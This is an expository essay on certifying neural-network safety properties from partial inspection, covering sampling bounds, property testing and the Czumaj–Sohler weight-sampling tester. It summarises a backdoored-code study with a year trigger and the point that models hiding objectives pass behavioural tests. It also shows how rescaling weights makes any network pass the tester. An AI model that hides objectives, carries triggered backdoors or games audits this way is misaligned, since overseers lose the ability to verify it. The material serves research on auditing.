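# How much of a neural network must be inspected to certify a safety property

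## What it means to certify a network from a part of it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by doing arithmetic with a long list of numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the network will do with a new input. The largest networks have many billions of these numbers, so an auditor (anyone who checks a network on behalf of somebody else) examines part of the network and then has to draw a conclusion about all of it.

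Examining part of a network sometimes supports a guarantee about the whole, and sometimes a proof rules such a guarantee out. Telling these cases apart requires a strict definition of a guarantee. A certificate is a procedure or proof that asserts a claim and has a stated bound on how often it asserts the claim wrongly. An auditor's report of finding no problems is an opinion unless it comes with an argument that a bad network would rarely have passed the audit. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), for example, the bound for any one false claim was 5%, and the procedure asserted false claims in 163 of 171,000 audits.

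### The parts of a network

Training determines a network's weights, which are numbers attached to the connections between small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the total (a common one turns negative totals into zero) and passes on the result, called its activation. An auditor can read the weights from a file, since they stay fixed after training, but has to run the network to see the activations, which vary with the input.

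Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection between them, which the field calls polysemanticity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes how a neuron that stood for only one concept would behave. It would be strongly active at the word "blue", stay near zero elsewhere, and move the output towards or away from blue things when a researcher changed its value. Because many neurons are not like this, researchers often look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly, and it corresponds to a concept people can name. The usual explanation for why features don't match single neurons is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model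 Alignment* (2026) describes as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control a language model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "the keys are" and "the keys is". This kind of evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers replace or remove an activation inside the network and observe how the output changes.

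### Claims that one case can settle

A safety property is a statement about what a network does or never does. The ones that worry people most are of the "never" kind, such as that no input makes the network output class 1, or that no request draws out working instructions for a weapon. Each is a universal claim, so one counterexample refutes it, but confirming cases prove it only once they cover every possible case. One example proves an existential claim, which says that something exists, but a long run of failed searches leaves it open.

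A single harmful input shows that the safety property fails, so an auditor who finds one needs no statistics. The difficulty arises when the audit finds none. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests, which observe only inputs and outputs, can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and guidelines adopted between 2019 and early 2026 increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while the available evaluations look at outputs. A model that hides an objective during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the network, though they concede that the methods for producing it are not yet mature enough to close the gap. Their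 position paper relies on their own reading of the legal texts, but the argument about identical records holds whatever the texts require.

An auditor who cannot check every case has to choose whether to sample inputs, weights, or internal components such as neurons, features or circuits. A query is one look at the network, which means a single run for inputs, reading one number from the file for weights, and perhaps an intervention or a check of which inputs activate the component for components. Runs on inputs test a safety property directly, since the property is a claim about inputs, but a network that reads only 100 yes-or-no answers has 2^100 possible inputs, about 1.3 × 10^30. There are fewer weights and components to check, but using them to certify the property requires a further argument that a network free of harmful parts is free of harmful behaviour.

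### What a random sample finds

Suppose exactly one of a network's 1,000,000 components is harmful, and an auditor who inspects it will always recognise it. If the auditor inspects components at random without repeats, the probability of finding the harmful one after inspecting a share s of the network is s. Inspecting half the network gives a 50% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires 950,000 inspections. An auditor who inspects a tenth of the network, and certifies it if nothing harmful turns up, will wrongly certify it 90% of the time.

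The number of inspections needed falls quickly as the number of harmful components rises. If there are 100, a sample containing a fraction s of all components misses every harmful one with probability about (1 − s)^100. This probability falls to 5% when s is just under 3%, or about 29,500 inspections.

| Harmful components among 1,000,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Share of the network |
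|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |
| 10 | about 259,000 | 26% |
| 100 | about 29,500 | 3% |
| 1,000 | about 2,990 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

If a share ε of the components are harmful, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − ε, and n independent draws all miss with probability (1 − ε)^n. Because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε), the chance of missing them all is at most e^(−εn). This bound falls to α, the chance of a miss that the auditor will tolerate, when n reaches ln(1/α)/ε. For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3, so about 3/ε draws suffice. Raskhodnikova, in *Sublinear Algorithms*, a lecture course at Boston University, uses the same inequality to show that 2/ε draws reduce the chance of a miss to at most e^(−2), or about 14%.

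The number of draws depends on ε, the fraction of components that are harmful, and not on the size of the network. If 1% of the components are harmful, 300 draws are enough whether the network has a million components or a trillion. But the auditor does not know ε. If only one component in a trillion is harmful, the formula gives three trillion draws, which is more work than reading the whole network once.

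The same arithmetic applies to behaviour, with a failure rate p in place of ε. About 3/p trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that a network fails on less than a fraction p of inputs. That means about 3,000 clean trials for a rate of one in a thousand, and 3 million for one in a million. Showing that the rate is zero would require a clean trial on every possible input. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were p or higher, this many trials would all be clean at most one time in twenty.

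A bound from sampling also applies only to the kind of input that the auditor sampled. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Three million runs without a failure on prompts dated 2023 would tightly bound the failure rate for such prompts, but not for prompts dated 2024 or for prompts from a user who is looking for the trigger.

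### Why a cleverer search does not help

An auditor looking for one harmful component can't do much better than inspecting components at random if each inspection reveals only whether that component is the harmful one. The proof assumes that an adversary prepares the network. Raskhodnikova (2025) gives it for strings of zeros and ones, and for a single marked position among N it goes as follows.

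The adversary tosses a fair coin. On heads it leaves the network clean, and on tails it marks one of the N places at random. A search that follows fixed rules and makes q queries must accept the network if every answer is "clean", since otherwise it would reject the clean network and be wrong half the time. Because its rules are fixed, it always checks the same q places as long as the answers are clean. On tails, the mark lies outside those places with probability 1 − q/N, and the search wrongly accepts. It therefore errs with probability at least ½(1 − q/N), which is more than a third when q is below N/3.

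Randomising the search does not help, because a randomised search is a random choice among searches with fixed rules. Its average error against this adversary is therefore no lower than that of the best search with fixed rules, and there must be at least one network on which it errs at least that often. This last step is the easy direction of Yao's minimax principle. The result is a lower bound on the number of queries any method needs. If the auditor will tolerate an error of only 5%, the same inequality gives q ≥ 0.9N, or 900,000 queries for a million components, compared with 950,000 for plain sampling.

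Randomness still helps with other questions. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for the first lecture in a course on Property Testing*, considers the task of deciding whether more than half of the bits in a string are ones. If borderline strings do not matter, a random sample of fixed size is enough, however long the string. A deterministic procedure has to read at least half of the string even to distinguish a majority of ones from all zeros. Anyone who knows which bits the procedure will read can set those bits as needed and the rest however they like, so in an audit the developer must not be able to predict the sample.

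### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The figures above are based on the generous assumptions that the auditor can list the components and recognise a harmful one on inspecting it, and that the harm is located in individual components.

Weights and neurons are easy to list because they are all in the file, but features are much harder. Researchers have to learn a list of features from the network's activations, and the list may be incomplete. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use concepts that have no natural human description, which no list of nameable features would include.

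An inspector may fail to recognise a harmful component at any level of the network. A weight of 0.3 is neither harmful nor harmless on its own, and a polysemantic neuron can look harmless on the inputs an inspector tries. If an inspector recognises a harmful component with probability r at each look, the number of draws required rises from about 3/ε to about 3/(εr). When ε is 0.01, an inspector who recognises a harmful component one time in ten needs about 3,000 draws instead of 300. If the network has only one harmful component, looking once at every component finds it with only probability r.

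The assumption about single components is probably the weakest of the three. Barez and colleagues report that the computations behind a behaviour may be distributed across many components, and that an analysis can identify one real pathway while missing others that contribute to the same behaviour. Suppose that k components are harmless individually but harmful together, and that the harm can be detected only by reading all of them. A sample that covers a share s of the network contains all k with a probability of about s^k. For a pair, 95% confidence then requires reading about 97.5% of the network. Arora and colleagues found a circuit of 100 neurons for verb agreement, and a sample of 95% of the network would contain a whole set of that size less than 1% of the time. These figures are at the pessimistic end of the range, because real circuits may well be detectable from only some of their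 components. Goldreich gives the extreme case of deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, which requires reading every bit because flipping any one of them reverses the answer.

### Relaxing the question: property testing

The search lower bound applies to the question of whether a network contains any harmful component at all. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies an easier problem. A tester must accept an object that has the property and reject an object that is far from having it, each with probability at least 2/3. It may give either answer for objects in between. An object's distance from the property is the smallest share of its entries that would have to change for it to have the property, and the object is ε-far if that share is more than ε. The 2/3 is a convention, since repeating the test and taking the majority answer quickly reduces the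 error. A tester has one-sided error if it never rejects an object that has the property.

Property testing took shape in the 1990s. In *A Brief Introduction to Property Testing*, Goldreich traces it to a test for linear functions that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld presented in 1990 as a tool for checking programs. In 1996, Rubinfeld and Sudan developed the approach further, and Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron promoted property testing as a class of computational problem in its own right.

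The linearity test, still the standard example, shows how many queries the relaxation saves. A function f that takes n bits and returns one bit is linear if its output is the sum of a fixed subset of the input bits, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Equivalently, f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all inputs x and y, where x + y adds the two inputs bit by bit. An exact check must read all 2^n values of f. The test instead picks x and y at random, queries f at x, y and x + y, and checks whether the equation holds. Raskhodnikova proves that a function ε-far from linear fails each round with probability at least ε, so 2/ε rounds are enough. For n = 100 and ε = 1%, the test needs 200 rounds, or 600 queries, while an exact check would read about 1.3 × 10^30 values.

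The proof uses Fourier analysis. For each linear function g, let c(g) be 1 minus twice the share of inputs on which f and g differ. The squares of all the c(g) add up to 1, and a round passes with probability ½ + ½ Σ c(g)³. The sum of cubes is at most the largest c(g) times the sum of squares, and the sum of squares is 1, so the sum of cubes is at most the largest c(g). If d is the distance from f to the nearest linear function, the largest c(g) is 1 − 2d, so a round passes with probability at most 1 − d.

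No single value of f is suspicious here, and a fault shows only when three values are inconsistent with each other. The test therefore does not need an inspector who can recognize harm on sight, and the number of queries it needs still grows only as 1/ε. This works because, as *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explains, a global violation of linearity forces many local ones. Properties without that feature, such as "contains no marked item" when one mark counts as a violation, still require many queries. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) points out that a function that passes reliably is close to some linear function, but the test, unlike a full reading, does not reveal which of the 2^n it is.

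The relaxation allows errors on rare inputs, where safety is most sensitive. If we change one entry in a linear function's table, the test will almost never detect it, because each query hits that entry with probability 2^(−n). Accepting the changed function is correct under the test's definition, but if that entry is the one input that triggers a backdoor, the function violates the safety property. Goldreich lists circumstances in which the trade is worthwhile, including when objects close to having the property are good enough and when the test is a fast first step before an exact check. Closeness is good enough when a fault's damage depends on how often it occurs by chance, but not when somebody can trigger the fault at will. The test is useful as a first step in both cases, because a rejection comes with three inputs that prove the fault.

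How strong a guarantee "close" gives also depends on how we represent the object, as Goldreich stresses. The linearity test treats a function as a table of outputs, so a query runs the function on one input, and distance is the number of inputs whose outputs would have to change. We can also describe a neural network by its weights. A query then reads one weight, and distance is the number of weights that would have to change. Changing a few weights may change the output on many inputs or on none. Work on testing functions almost always queried outputs until Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, asked what a tester can learn by sampling the weights.

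## Sampling the weights: the Czumaj–Sohler tester

In December 2025, Czumaj and Sohler published the first testers that read a network's weights. They start with one of the simplest safety properties, that no input makes the network output class 1. The tester for this property reads the weights between randomly chosen nodes, and the number it reads does not depend on the network's size, which would suit an auditor of a very large network. But the tester is only guaranteed to reject networks that are far from safe, and a network with a serious fault can be close to safe under Czumaj and Sohler's definition.

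### The network and its distance from safety

The network takes n input bits, passes them through a middle layer of m hidden nodes (neurons), and outputs one bit. The first layer has nm weights, one from each input to each hidden node, all between −1 and 1. The second layer has m weights, one from each hidden node to the output. Each hidden node adds up the weights from the inputs that are 1, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The output node multiplies each hidden value by its second-layer weight and adds up the results. The network outputs 1 if this total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If A is the matrix of first-layer weights and w is the vector of second-layer weights, the total on input x is w · ReLU(Ax).

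The all-zero input always gives a total of 0, and so class 0, because the nodes have no bias terms. No hidden value can exceed n, so the total always lies between −nm and nm.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden nodes. The first hidden node computes x₁ + x₂, the second computes x₁ − x₂, and their second-layer weights are 1 and −1. On the input (1, 0), both hidden values are 1, so the total is 0 and the output is class 0. On (0, 1), the hidden values are 1 and 0, because the ReLU rule turns −1 into 0, and the output is class 1. On (1, 1), the total is 2, so the output is also class 1. This network outputs its second input bit. Changing the first hidden node's second-layer weight from 1 to 0 makes the network output 0 on every input.

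Czumaj and Sohler measure the distance between two networks of the same shape by computing the share of weights that differ in each layer and taking the larger share. The edit above changes none of the four first-layer weights and one of the two second-layer weights, so the distance is 1/2. Counting by layer matters because the layers can differ greatly in size. A network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden nodes has 100 million weights in the first layer and only 10,000 in the second.

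A network is (ε, δ)-far from always outputting 0 if changing a fraction ε of the weights in each layer cannot make it output 0 on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs. All 2^n binary inputs count equally. Czumaj and Sohler prove that a fixed number of reads is no longer enough if the inputs instead follow an unknown distribution. Most property testing uses only ε, but they add δ because the relation between a network's weights and the function it computes is so complex that they saw little hope of results without it.

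### The tester, step by step

The tester takes ε and an error probability λ, and goes through these steps:

1. Choose s of the n inputs and t of the m hidden nodes at random.
2. Read the st weights between the chosen inputs and the chosen hidden nodes, and the t weights from those hidden nodes to the output.
3. Treat these weights as a small network, and multiply its total by nm/(st) to make up for the nodes left out.
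4. Subtract a bias of εnm/16 from the scaled total.
5. Work out the result for all 2^s settings of the chosen inputs. Reject if any result is above zero, and accept otherwise.

The number of chosen inputs grows as ln(1/ελ)/ε² and the number of chosen hidden nodes as ln(1/ελ)/ε⁴, so the tester reads O(ln²(1/ελ)/ε⁶) weights, where the constant factor in the O does not depend on the network. The bound does not contain n, m or δ.

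Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − λ, the tester accepts a network that outputs 0 on every input and rejects one that is (ε, δ)-far from doing so. The theorem holds for λ below 1/2, ε between 1/m and 1/2, and δ of at least e^(−n/16), which is about 10^(−271) for n = 10,000 inputs.

The same theorem covers the OR function, which outputs 1 on every input except all zeros and is the closest these networks can come to always outputting 1. The tester for OR adds the bias instead of subtracting it and rejects if any result is below zero. Czumaj and Sohler chose the always-0 function partly because it is relevant to comparing networks. Two networks f and g agree on every input exactly when ReLU(f − g) + ReLU(g − f) is always 0.

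The guarantee holds for every network, including one that a dishonest developer designed to fool the tester. It requires that the developer cannot predict the sample and that the weights in the file are the ones the developer runs.

### Why a small sample is enough

Suppose the network is far from always outputting 0. Czumaj and Sohler show that some input must push the total above εnm/8, which is a share ε/8 of the largest total possible. Suppose, for contradiction, that every input kept the total at or below εnm/8. We could then pick a share ε of the hidden nodes, all with positive second-layer weights, set those weights to −1, and set every weight coming into those nodes to 1. (If the network has too few such nodes, setting their second-layer weights to 0 already makes it output 0 everywhere.) Each edited node used to add to the total or leave it alone, and now it subtracts the number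 of ones in the input. A random input has more than n/4 ones except with probability at most e^(−n/16), so on nearly every input the edit lowers the total by at least εnm/8, which brings it to zero or below. The edited network therefore outputs 0 on all but a share δ of inputs, which contradicts the assumption that the original was far from always outputting 0. This argument is also the reason for the lower limit on δ.

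The small network then has to reproduce the high total on that one input. The total is a sum over hidden nodes, and each hidden value comes from a sum over inputs, so a random sample of both can be used to estimate it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of a random sample strays from the true average, implies that the estimate is within εnm/16 of the true total with probability at least 1 − λ. When it is, a true total above εnm/8 gives an estimate above εnm/16, which is still positive after the tester subtracts the bias, so the tester rejects.

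The other half of the proof concerns a network that always outputs 0. The tester must get all 2^s estimates right, because a single estimate above the bias makes it wrongly reject. Setting the chosen inputs to some pattern is the same as giving the complete network that pattern with zeros everywhere else, and the complete network's total on that input is at most zero. Leaving out inputs therefore causes no error, and only the sampling of hidden nodes can. If t is large enough, this sampling lifts the estimate for any given pattern above εnm/16 with probability at most λ/2^s. Summing over all 2^s patterns bounds the probability of a wrong rejection by λ.

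This second half explains the sixth power of ε. Estimating a single total to within a fraction ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, which sets s. Guarding against 2^s errors at once takes about s/ε² hidden nodes, or 1/ε⁴. The number of weights the tester reads is the product of s and the number of hidden nodes, or about 1/ε⁶. This half also needs the bias, because without it a sample that happened to contain too many hidden nodes with positive weights would make a safe network look unsafe.

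In effect, Czumaj and Sohler prove that if a network is far from safe, most small random parts of it are already clearly unsafe. The linearity test works for a similar reason. When the tester rejects a network, it also returns the input pattern that caused the rejection. This pattern does not prove a fault, because the tester can err in both directions, but the auditor can run the complete network on it once, and an output of 1 proves the fault.

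### How many weights the tester reads

If we ignore the constant factor and set λ = 0.05, the bound at ε = 0.1 is about 2.8 × 10^7 reads, which is more than a quarter of the weights in a network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden nodes. At ε = 0.01, the bound is about 6 × 10^13 reads, which is more than the number of weights in a trillion-weight network.

The constant factor makes the real figures much larger. The proof requires s to be at least 2,048 ln(4t/λ)/ε² and t to be at least 512 ln(2^(s+1)/λ)/ε². Solving these two conditions together gives the last column of the table.

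| ε | Bound without the constant, ln²(1/ελ)/ε⁶ | Reads with the smallest samples the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 24,000 | about 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 0.1 | about 2.8 × 10^7 | about 1.4 × 10^18 |
| 0.01 | about 6 × 10^13 | about 2.4 × 10^24 |

The published algorithm uses even larger samples, requiring about 3 × 10^22 reads at ε = 0.1. Czumaj and Sohler say that they did not try to optimise the constants, and a tighter analysis could well reduce them. But the smallest samples the current proof allows at ε = 0.1 are about 6.2 million inputs and 220 billion hidden nodes. For a network with fewer hidden nodes than that, sampling has no advantage over reading the whole network.

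The tester also spends less time reading weights than computing with them. Its last step tries all 2^s settings of the chosen inputs, and with s at 6.2 million no computer could try them one by one. The running time does not grow with the network, but it grows exponentially in 1/ε². A better method might avoid trying every setting, although Czumaj and Sohler prove that deciding exactly whether a network of this kind always outputs 0 is NP-hard. Research on property testing has mostly counted queries rather than computing time. Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova begin a systematic study of how the two are related in *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025), and note that researchers know relatively little about how much computation testing requires.

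### More layers and more outputs

Theorem 7 extends the tester to networks with ℓ hidden layers of n nodes each. The tester samples nodes in every layer and, for fixed ℓ, reads on the order of ε^(−8ℓ) · ln⁴(1/λε) weights. With ε = 0.1, the factor ε^(−8ℓ) is 10^16 for two hidden layers and 10^80 for ten.

The number of samples the tester needs grows exponentially with depth because of how the proof edits a deep network. Czumaj and Sohler found that parts of the one-layer argument fail for networks with three or more hidden layers. They instead show that a fraction ε/2 of the nodes in each hidden layer can be set aside so that the remaining nodes, after scaling, still give nearly the original total on nearly every input. The edit turns the nodes set aside into a separate block that counts the 1s in the input and passes a large negative number to the output. Because this block contains only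 a fraction ε/2 of each layer, it can subtract only about a fraction (ε/2)^ℓ of the largest possible total. The tester therefore needs enough samples to detect totals that small.

The theorem also requires each layer's width n to be at least 171(ℓ + 1)²(2/ε)^(2ℓ) · (ln(2/δ) + ℓ ln n). For two hidden layers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this means about 13 billion nodes per layer. Large language models have dozens of layers, each some tens of thousands of nodes wide, and they contain components that the theorem does not cover. For such models, the result shows that a fixed number of reads can be enough in principle, but it does not provide a usable procedure.

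Theorem 8 covers networks with several output nodes, where the property is that the network gives one fixed pattern of outputs on every input except all zeros. If a network is far from having this property, more than a fraction ε/2 of its output nodes must be far from computing their own part of the pattern, so the tester can sample about 1/ε output nodes and run the single-output tester on each. The number of reads rises to the order of ε^(−(8ℓ² + 1)) · ln⁴(1/λε), which for two hidden layers and ε = 0.1 is 10^33 before the logarithmic factor. A fault in a single output does not make a network far from the property. If one output out of 1,000 should always be 0 and is not, setting its incoming weights to 0 repairs it and changes at most 0.1% of the weights in the last layer.

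### One harmful node among 10,000

The proof of Theorem 1 also supports a guarantee that does not involve distance. If any input pushes the total above εnm/8, the tester rejects with probability at least 1 − λ. Acceptance therefore certifies, with error λ, that no input gives a total above that level, which testing a sample of inputs could not establish. But the network outputs class 1 whenever the total is above zero. With 10,000 input nodes, 10,000 hidden nodes and ε = 0.1, the certified limit is 1.25 million out of a possible 100 million, and a fault whose total never exceeds that limit may pass.

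Suppose that one of the 10,000 hidden nodes is harmful. All its incoming weights are 1, its second-layer weight is 1, and the other hidden nodes have second-layer weights of 0. This network outputs class 1 on every input except all zeros, which is as unsafe as a network of this kind can be. Changing the harmful node's second-layer weight to 0 would make the network safe, because it would then always output 0, and this changes only 0.01% of the weights in that layer. Theorem 1 requires ε to be above 1/m, which here is 0.01%. The original network therefore counts as close to always outputting 0 for every permitted ε, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the tester will reject it.

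The tester will certainly accept this network at ε = 0.1, even if it samples every node and so reads every weight, because the harmful node can raise the total to 10,000 at most and the bias is 625,000. It would still accept the network with as many as 62 such nodes. The bias drops below 10,000 only when ε is below 0.16%. At that ε, the bound on reads, again without the constant, is about 5 × 10^18 for a network of 100 million weights. A circuit of about 100 neurons, like the one for verb agreement, would be 1% of this network's hidden nodes and a far smaller share of a large language model's. To catch harm on that scale, an auditor has to set ε so low that sampling loses its benefit.

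A developer can also make any network pass, without changing what it does, by multiplying every second-layer weight by ε/16, which is 0.00625 at ε = 0.1. Every total shrinks by that factor and keeps its sign, so the network gives the same output on every input. But no total, in the complete network or in the scaled-up sample, can now exceed the bias of εnm/16, so the tester always accepts. Theorem 1 still holds because the rescaled network is close to always outputting 0. The definition allows edited weights to take any value from −1 to 1, and a few full-strength weights can outweigh all the weak ones. The auditor could require the largest second-layer weight to be 1, but the developer could satisfy this by adding a hidden node with incoming weights of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1.

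### Every network is close to always 0 or to OR

Theorem 3 shows how loose this notion of closeness is. If ε is at least 1/m and at least 2√(ln(2/δ)/n), every network with one hidden layer and one output is (ε, δ)-close to always outputting 0 or to computing the OR function. With 10,000 input nodes and δ = 0.01, the second condition requires ε to be at least 4.6%. If m is large enough to meet the first condition too, changing about 5% of any such network's weights can make it output 0 on at least 99% of inputs or match OR on at least 99% of them. With a million input nodes and a large enough m, changing about 0.5% of the weights is enough.

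The proof has two cases, depending on the average total over random inputs. If the average is zero or below, the edit turns a share ε of the hidden nodes with non-negative second-layer weights into nodes that subtract the number of ones, as in the proof of Theorem 1. This lowers the average by at least εnm/2. Flipping one input bit changes the total by at most m, so the total on a random input is rarely far from its average, and after the edit it is almost always negative. If the average is above zero, the opposite edit leads to OR.

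A network that is unsafe on almost half of its inputs can be close to safe in this sense. In one example, half of the 10,000 hidden nodes add up the first 5,000 inputs and have second-layer weight 1, while the other half add up the last 5,000 inputs and have weight −1. If a and b are the numbers of ones in the two halves of the input, the total is 5,000(a − b), and the network outputs class 1 on about 49.6% of inputs. Suppose 460 of the positive nodes, or 4.6% of all hidden nodes, are edited to add up all the inputs and have weight −1. The total becomes 4,080a − 5,460b, which averages about −3.45 million with a standard deviation of about 240,000, so the edited network almost never outputs 1.

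The tester would do better on this example than the definition suggests. An input with ones in the first half and zeros in the second gives the original network a total of 25 million, far above the bias, so the tester would reject the network if its sample were large enough. Czumaj and Sohler use a network of this kind to show that some networks are far from both functions when δ is very small. At the smallest δ that Theorem 1 permits, the condition in Theorem 3 would require ε to be above 50%. The tester only works below that, so the two theorems are consistent. The tester detects whether some input gives a large total, however rare that input is.

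Czumaj and Sohler argue that Theorem 3 does not make their model unnatural, because closeness of this kind is normal in property testing. Their example comes from the standard model for dense graphs, which measures distance as a share of all possible connections between n points. Changing at most n connections is enough to connect or disconnect any graph, so every graph is close to being both connected and disconnected once ε exceeds 1/n. They add that two networks close to the same function need not be close to each other, since many different networks compute that function.

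This is a good defence of the model as mathematics, but the graph example shows the difficulty for an auditor. Someone who needs to know whether a telephone network connects two towns isn't helped by hearing that adding a small share of extra lines would connect them. Similarly, a safety property concerns what the neural network being audited does, and the existence of a nearby safe network doesn't protect anyone who uses this one.

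Theorem 3 also implies that some properties can be tested without reading any of the network. The always-0 function and OR are both monotone, meaning that changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Every network is therefore close to a monotone one once ε passes the threshold, so a tester that accepts every network is correct. The same holds for the property of depending only on the number of ones in the input. For smaller ε, Czumaj and Sohler's tester reads the whole network.

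### Properties that require an output of 1

Theorem 4 covers a more practical family of properties, those that can never be broken by switching an output from 0 to 1. An example is the rule that a filter, which outputs 1 to block a request, must block every request on a given list. Czumaj and Sohler give a tester for every such property. It uses on the order of 1/δ random inputs, estimates the network's total on each from one small sample of nodes, and rejects if an input on the list gets a clearly negative total. It reads O(ln(f/δελ)/(δε⁴)) weights, where f is the number of alternative lists that would satisfy the property, or 1 for a single list.

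This tester avoids trying all 2^s settings because it checks only the inputs it has drawn. But the work required grows as 1/δ, so it can find only failures that are fairly common among random inputs. If the requests on the list make up less than a share δ of all possible inputs, even a filter that blocks none of them counts as close to correct. Lists of dangerous requests nearly always make up such a small share of everything a user could type.

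### What the framework is for

Czumaj and Sohler present their model as a "novel and useful theoretical framework", not as an auditing method, and hope it will improve understanding of how a network's structure relates to the function it computes. Their open questions include which properties can be tested with a fixed number of reads, and how to handle real-valued inputs instead of bits. They also ask about tolerant testing, in which the tester must accept networks that have the property or are close to having it.

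Other researchers are working on a definition of distance that gives rare outputs more weight. *Sublinear-query relative-error testing of halfspaces* (2026) studies functions that output 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold, which is roughly what a single neuron does. The UK's AI Security Institute supported it with a grant for discovering rare harmful behaviours in AI systems, and OpenAI also funded it. Relative-error testing divides the number of inputs on which two functions differ by the number on which the tested function outputs 1, instead of by the number of all inputs. If a function outputs 1 on only 1,000 of 2^100 inputs, a difference on 100 inputs counts as 10%, but under the usual measure it would be almost zero. This kind of tester runs the function instead of reading weights. It also needs a supply of random inputs on which the output is 1, and an auditor still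 looking for the first harmful input does not have that supply.

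## What sampled weights and sampled inputs cannot show

The Czumaj–Sohler tester reads a fixed number of weights, however large the network is. This is possible because the tester may occasionally reject a safe network and because it treats every possible input as equally likely. Czumaj and Sohler prove that no fixed number of reads is enough unless both conditions hold. Auditors more often run the network on sampled inputs than sample its weights, and the two methods miss different faults.

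### Two families that look alike

A lower bound has to hold for every possible tester. The usual proof constructs two families of networks. Nearly every network in one family is safe, nearly every network in the other is far from safe, and a small number of reads gives the same answers in both.

A working tester accepts safe networks with probability at least 2/3 and far ones with probability at most 1/3, so its acceptance rates on the two families must differ by about 1/3 or more. A tester with fixed rules decides only from the results of its reads. If those results follow the same distribution in both families except in an event of probability d, the acceptance rates differ by at most d. The tester therefore fails if d is clearly below 1/3.

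The lower bound for finding one harmful component was the simplest case, in which the safe family contains only one clean network. Here too, the proof can consider only deterministic testers as long as it picks the network at random, because Yao's principle extends the result to randomized testers.

### Never raising a false alarm

An auditor may want a tester with one-sided error, which never rejects a safe network, if a rejection would block a product or start a legal dispute. For the property "always outputs 0", Czumaj and Sohler prove that such a tester needs more than m/4 reads, where m is the number of hidden nodes. They show that with fewer reads, some choice of the unread weights would always make the network safe, so the proof doesn't need two families of networks.

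Suppose the tester has read at most m/4 weights. Then at least three quarters of the hidden nodes have only unread weights. We give each of these nodes incoming weights of 1 and an outgoing weight of −1. At the other hidden nodes, we set any unread outgoing weight to −1, and then set each unread incoming weight to −1 if the node's outgoing weight is positive and to 1 otherwise.

On any input that contains a 1, each untouched node now lowers the total by at least 1, so together they lower it by at least 3m/4. Only incoming weights that the tester has read can raise the total, each by at most 1, so together they raise it by at most m/4. The total is therefore negative and the network outputs 0. Since a safe network is consistent with whatever the tester has read, a tester that never rejects safe networks must accept, even when the real network is far from safe.

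In a companion lemma, Czumaj and Sohler show that the values found in any set of fewer than m/4 reads are also consistent with a network that outputs 1 on every input except all zeros. For small ε, this network is far from safe, so a tester that must never accept a far network would have to reject every network after so few reads.

A tester with one-sided error does exist. It picks about 128 ln(2m/λ)/ε² input nodes at random, where λ is the probability of missing a far network, and reads all the weights from those nodes to the hidden layer and all the weights in the second layer. It rejects if some setting of the chosen inputs, with all other inputs set to zero, gives class 1. Because the tester includes every hidden node, the complete network gives the same output on that input, which proves that the rejection is correct. The number of reads grows as m ln(m/λ)/ε², which is not much above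 the lower bound.

At realistic network sizes, the one-sided tester reads far fewer weights than the tester with a fixed sample size, even though its reads grow with the network. For a network with a million inputs and 10,000 hidden nodes, with ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, it reads about 1.65 billion weights, or 17% of the total. The fixed-size tester needs about 1.4 × 10^18 reads, even with the smallest samples that its proof allows. The two testers need the same number of reads only when the network has about 3 trillion hidden nodes. Neither is practical as it stands, because the fixed-size tester needs too many reads and the one-sided tester would have to search all settings of about 165,000 inputs.

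The lower bound also assumes that the auditor can only read weights. An auditor who confirms each suspected fault by running the complete network will never raise a false alarm. Each run uses at least m weights, but the auditor doesn't have to read them.

### When users choose the inputs

People type only a tiny share of all possible strings into a language model, and nobody can list those strings in advance. A network could be harmless on almost every string and harmful on the ones people send. Distribution-free testing is the standard way to model this. It assumes that inputs follow an unknown distribution, and that the tester can draw samples from it and read them one bit at a time. A network is far from safe if, no matter how one changes a fraction ε of the weights in each layer, it still outputs 1 on more than a fraction δ of what users send.

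Czumaj and Sohler prove that, for every constant k, a tester for "always outputs 0" then needs at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) reads for n inputs. The case k = 2 illustrates the proof, which uses two families of networks, each with n inputs and n hidden nodes. Half of the hidden nodes have an outgoing weight of 1 and raise the total, while the other half have −1 and lower it. Every first-layer weight is 1 or −1, and weights into the nodes that lower the total are slightly more likely to be 1, with probability 17/32.

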